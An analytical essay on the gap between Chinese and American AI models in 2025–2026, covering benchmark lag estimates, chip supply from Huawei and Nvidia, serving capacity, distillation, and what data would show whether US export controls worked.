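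Another approach is to compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, applied this method to data from the research organisation METR and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

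| Models | Date of estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | December 2025 | 7 months on average | ECI, Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | 8 months | CAISI's tests, NIST |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI, in NDTV |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | Intelligence Index, scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | ECI, scaling01 |
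| Best open models | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of tasks, in Tom's Hardware |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Progress Index, Raschka |

### Why models can be further behind in use

Developers can train a model for public benchmarks deliberately, or inadvertently when the questions end up in its training text. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six on the public ones.

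Developers also choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. A week later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases and K3 in none. CAISI and the UK's AISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

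A benchmark score usually leaves out how long a model takes to answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 wrote 32.9 tokens per second, compared with 73.4 for Claude Fable 5, and needed about twice as many tokens as a typical model to complete the Artificial Analysis tests. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was the fastest in the same comparison at 176.8 tokens per second, so Chinese models aren't slow in general. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz allowed for K3's uneven performance and guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

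American companies' unreleased models add to the lag. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. Chinese companies also test models before release, so the delay affects the comparison only if American companies wait longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models may gain a further advantage by learning directly from users' feedback.

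For many customers, however, the practical lag is smaller than the benchmarks suggest, or doesn't matter. A company that sorts documents or answers routine questions may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were open-weight models from China. But about a year earlier, between May and September 2025, closed models took 96 per cent of revenue from models on OpenRouter.

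### The gap in computing power

American companies designed the chips that provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Stanford figures cited by the American Action Forum. Nvidia accounted for 67 per cent, Google for 18 and Amazon for 11, which leaves at most 4 per cent for Huawei. These shares are a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies can use, although they are often taken as a measure of the American lead. Nvidia's share includes H20 chips in Chinese data centres and Blackwell chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

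The best-known comparison of Chinese and American chip supplies is between the 200,000 AI chips that Huawei was due to make in 2025 and the million or so that Nvidia reportedly sold to China in 2024. Brookings gives Nvidia's revenue from H20s in 2024 as $12 billion to $15 billion, which at $12,000 each would be 1 million to 1.25 million chips. Counting chips makes Huawei look weaker than it was, because its 910C calculates about five times as fast as the H20. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs and all of Nvidia's were H20s, the totals would be:

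| | Chips | Computing speed, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025 forecast | 200,000 | about 152,000 | about 191,000 |
| Nvidia sales to China, 2024 | 1,000,000 | about 150,000 | about 1,194,000 |

On paper, Huawei's chips would match Nvidia's in computing speed but provide only a sixth of the memory bandwidth. In practice they would probably do worse, since engineers have had trouble getting close to the chips' theoretical speed.

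Much of Huawei's chip supply also came from Taiwan. Until 2024, Huawei worked with a shell company that illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei's 2025 output therefore overstates what Chinese factories could make.

Figures for 2026 suggest fast growth, but they come from weaker sources. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), an article hostile to the controls. If that is right, the 2026 revenue would be about as much as Nvidia earned from H20s in 2024. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 200,000 chips in the forecast gives $37,500 per chip, so Huawei may have sold more chips than expected or included whole servers in the total.

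According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to under 60 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since put that share at effectively zero. Chinese suppliers can hold a high share of the market without meeting demand. If the United States and Beijing both keep Nvidia out, Huawei's share will rise even if it doesn't increase production.

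Brookings attributes Chinese companies' shortage of computing power to both the export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise the money for them.

Epoch AI's data suggest how Chinese models stayed close despite this gap. The May 2025 update of R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical ECI scores, 142.2 and 142.0. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Sonnet 3.3 × 10²⁵, about eight times as many. The R1 update came out three months after Sonnet. If the computing power needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, three months of progress would explain only a factor of 1.4. DeepSeek may have been more efficient,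 it may have learned from other companies' models, or the estimate for Sonnet may be too high. The figures also leave out failed experiments and the training of any models that DeepSeek learned from.

### Service at scale and data centres abroad

A shortage of computing power is easier to see when a Chinese company has to serve many users. Taboga reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions after K3's release because demand exceeded its capacity. DeepSeek had the same problem with R1 and V4. American companies run short too, so these cases would be better evidence if someone had counted how often each country's services turn users away.

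Open weights let Chinese companies avoid part of the problem, because other companies can run the models on their own chips. CAISI, for example, tested V4-Pro on rented H200s and B200s, which DeepSeek could not freely buy. But large models still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3's weights take about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends a set-up with at least 64 chips.

The shortage has had less effect on companies that build products with AI. Jia Zijian, founder of the education technology company Inspired AI, told AFP that few such companies train their own models and that those few don't need very powerful chips, according to The Straits Times.

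Chinese companies have had little success supplying AI hardware abroad. According to AI Frontiers, the only known announced deal for Huawei's AI chips outside China as of July 2025 was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Chinese cloud companies couldn't build much AI infrastructure abroad because they had no competitive chips of their own.

### Does the AI Frontiers assessment still hold?

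AI Frontiers used these differences to judge the export controls in July 2025. It concluded that the controls had significantly slowed China's chipmaking, hardly affected the quality of its models, and severely limited its role in AI infrastructure abroad.

The conclusion about chipmaking is the best supported because it rests on a purchase that the United States is known to have stopped. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Manufacturers use these machines, which cost over $100 million each, to make the most advanced chips. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC, though how large it would have become is speculation.

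The 2026 evidence mostly supports this conclusion. Huawei's sales are growing, but it may need more than a year to deliver 160,000 chips to DeepSeek. AI Frontiers called China a "marginal producer" of AI chips. That still describes China's share of the world's computing power, but Chinese chipmakers are no longer marginal in their own market.

In 2025, AI Frontiers relied on benchmarks that showed Chinese and American models to be fairly evenly matched. Public benchmarks from 2026 show similar results, but private tests and hacking tasks show larger gaps. AI Frontiers also warned that the gap might grow within a year or two as American companies built larger clusters. CAISI's data suggest that this has started to happen, but the UK's AISI found that the gap was shrinking.

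AI Frontiers didn't anticipate how China's position abroad would change. The world's AI data centres still run overwhelmingly on American chip designs, so Huawei's absence still matters. But Chinese companies have become important tenants of data centres in Southeast Asia, and developers abroad have begun using many Chinese models on American chips. The controls have limited China's exports of AI hardware much more than its exports of AI models.

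### Why the gaps don't reveal the effect of the controls

The controls may have widened the gap between Chinese and American models even if it is still small. This is hard to test because there is no China without controls to compare. Even a before-and-after comparison is difficult, because Epoch AI's estimate starts in 2023, after the first chip controls. If Chinese models would otherwise have caught up, as Allen thinks possible, a lag of seven months would be a success for the controls.

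The lag also depends on things other than chips. DeepSeek's V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index, according to yaroslavvb. R1, which came out less than a month later, was 130 days behind on the Progress Index, according to Raschka. The indexes differ, but much of the improvement came from extra training that used about 5 per cent as much computing power as V3's training. A company can therefore catch up a lot on benchmarks without many more chips.

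American companies can buy any chip they can afford, but some have still fallen behind. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Raschka found that it was 175 days behind the frontier, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Google designed the chips behind 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, yet scaling01 found in July that Google had fallen behind Chinese companies on the Intelligence Index. Since companies with plenty of chips can fall this far behind, a Chinese company's lag is weak evidence of how a chip shortage has affected it.

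For similar reasons, the large gap in computing power doesn't prove that the controls worked. American companies spent far more and might have led by a wide margin even without the controls. Some of the Chinese companies' chip shortage in 2026 also resulted from Beijing's decision to keep out most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell. The controls were meant to limit what China could do with AI, so a chip shortage counts as a success only if it has that effect.

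Recent figures are misleading because export controls take time to have an effect. The H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally keep working for years. K3.1 Pro came out before the remote-access rule, so its lag on 3 December is not evidence of what the rule will do.

Chinese companies also learn from American models. Scaling01 found that Chinese companies began improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index from about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation is one possible explanation, but it may also be easier to catch up than to lead, and Chinese companies may have trained for the skills the index tests. The White House claimed that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, but Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reported that some experts doubted this. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out,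 which left little time to use Fable 5's output.

Open publication lets China and the United States use each other's methods. According to CSIS, researchers at American universities reproduced some of DeepSeek's results within weeks, and American companies started adapting its techniques. When both countries use the same methods, the gap between their models shrinks or stays constant regardless of which country discovered the methods, and it no longer reflects how productive each country's research is.

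### What data would separate the causes

Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and the remote-access rule followed in November. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could now grow to nine months. If it does, the overall figure won't show which change was responsible, because the two came so close together.

Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the effects of the rule from those of the new defences. A company that rented many chips abroad but did little distillation should suffer mainly from the rule, while one that rented few chips but distilled heavily should suffer mainly from the defences. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. Such cases would be useful evidence, but a single company's delay could have other causes. Researchers would need to know how many chips each company owned and rented, and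 when.

BIS may soon have some data on how much computing power Chinese customers rent. Data centres above the remote-access threshold must apply for licences, and their applications should include these figures. If BIS published totals by company or country, analysts could check whether the companies that lost the most access also fell furthest behind.

Evaluators could isolate the effect of distillation by testing Chinese models on private tasks unlike any that American models have been used for, and repeating the tests as access to American models becomes harder. To separate the effect of the controls from that of a lack of money, they would need records of chip orders that Chinese companies could pay for but that sellers or governments refused. The records would also need to give the reason for each refusal, because Beijing blocked some H200 orders that had American licences.

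Better measures of use would also help. The number of tokens Chinese companies generate for customers, the price and speed of their services, and how often they turn users away would show whether a chip shortage limits the spread of AI. Benchmarks can't show this, because a model gets the same score whether a thousand people use it or a billion.
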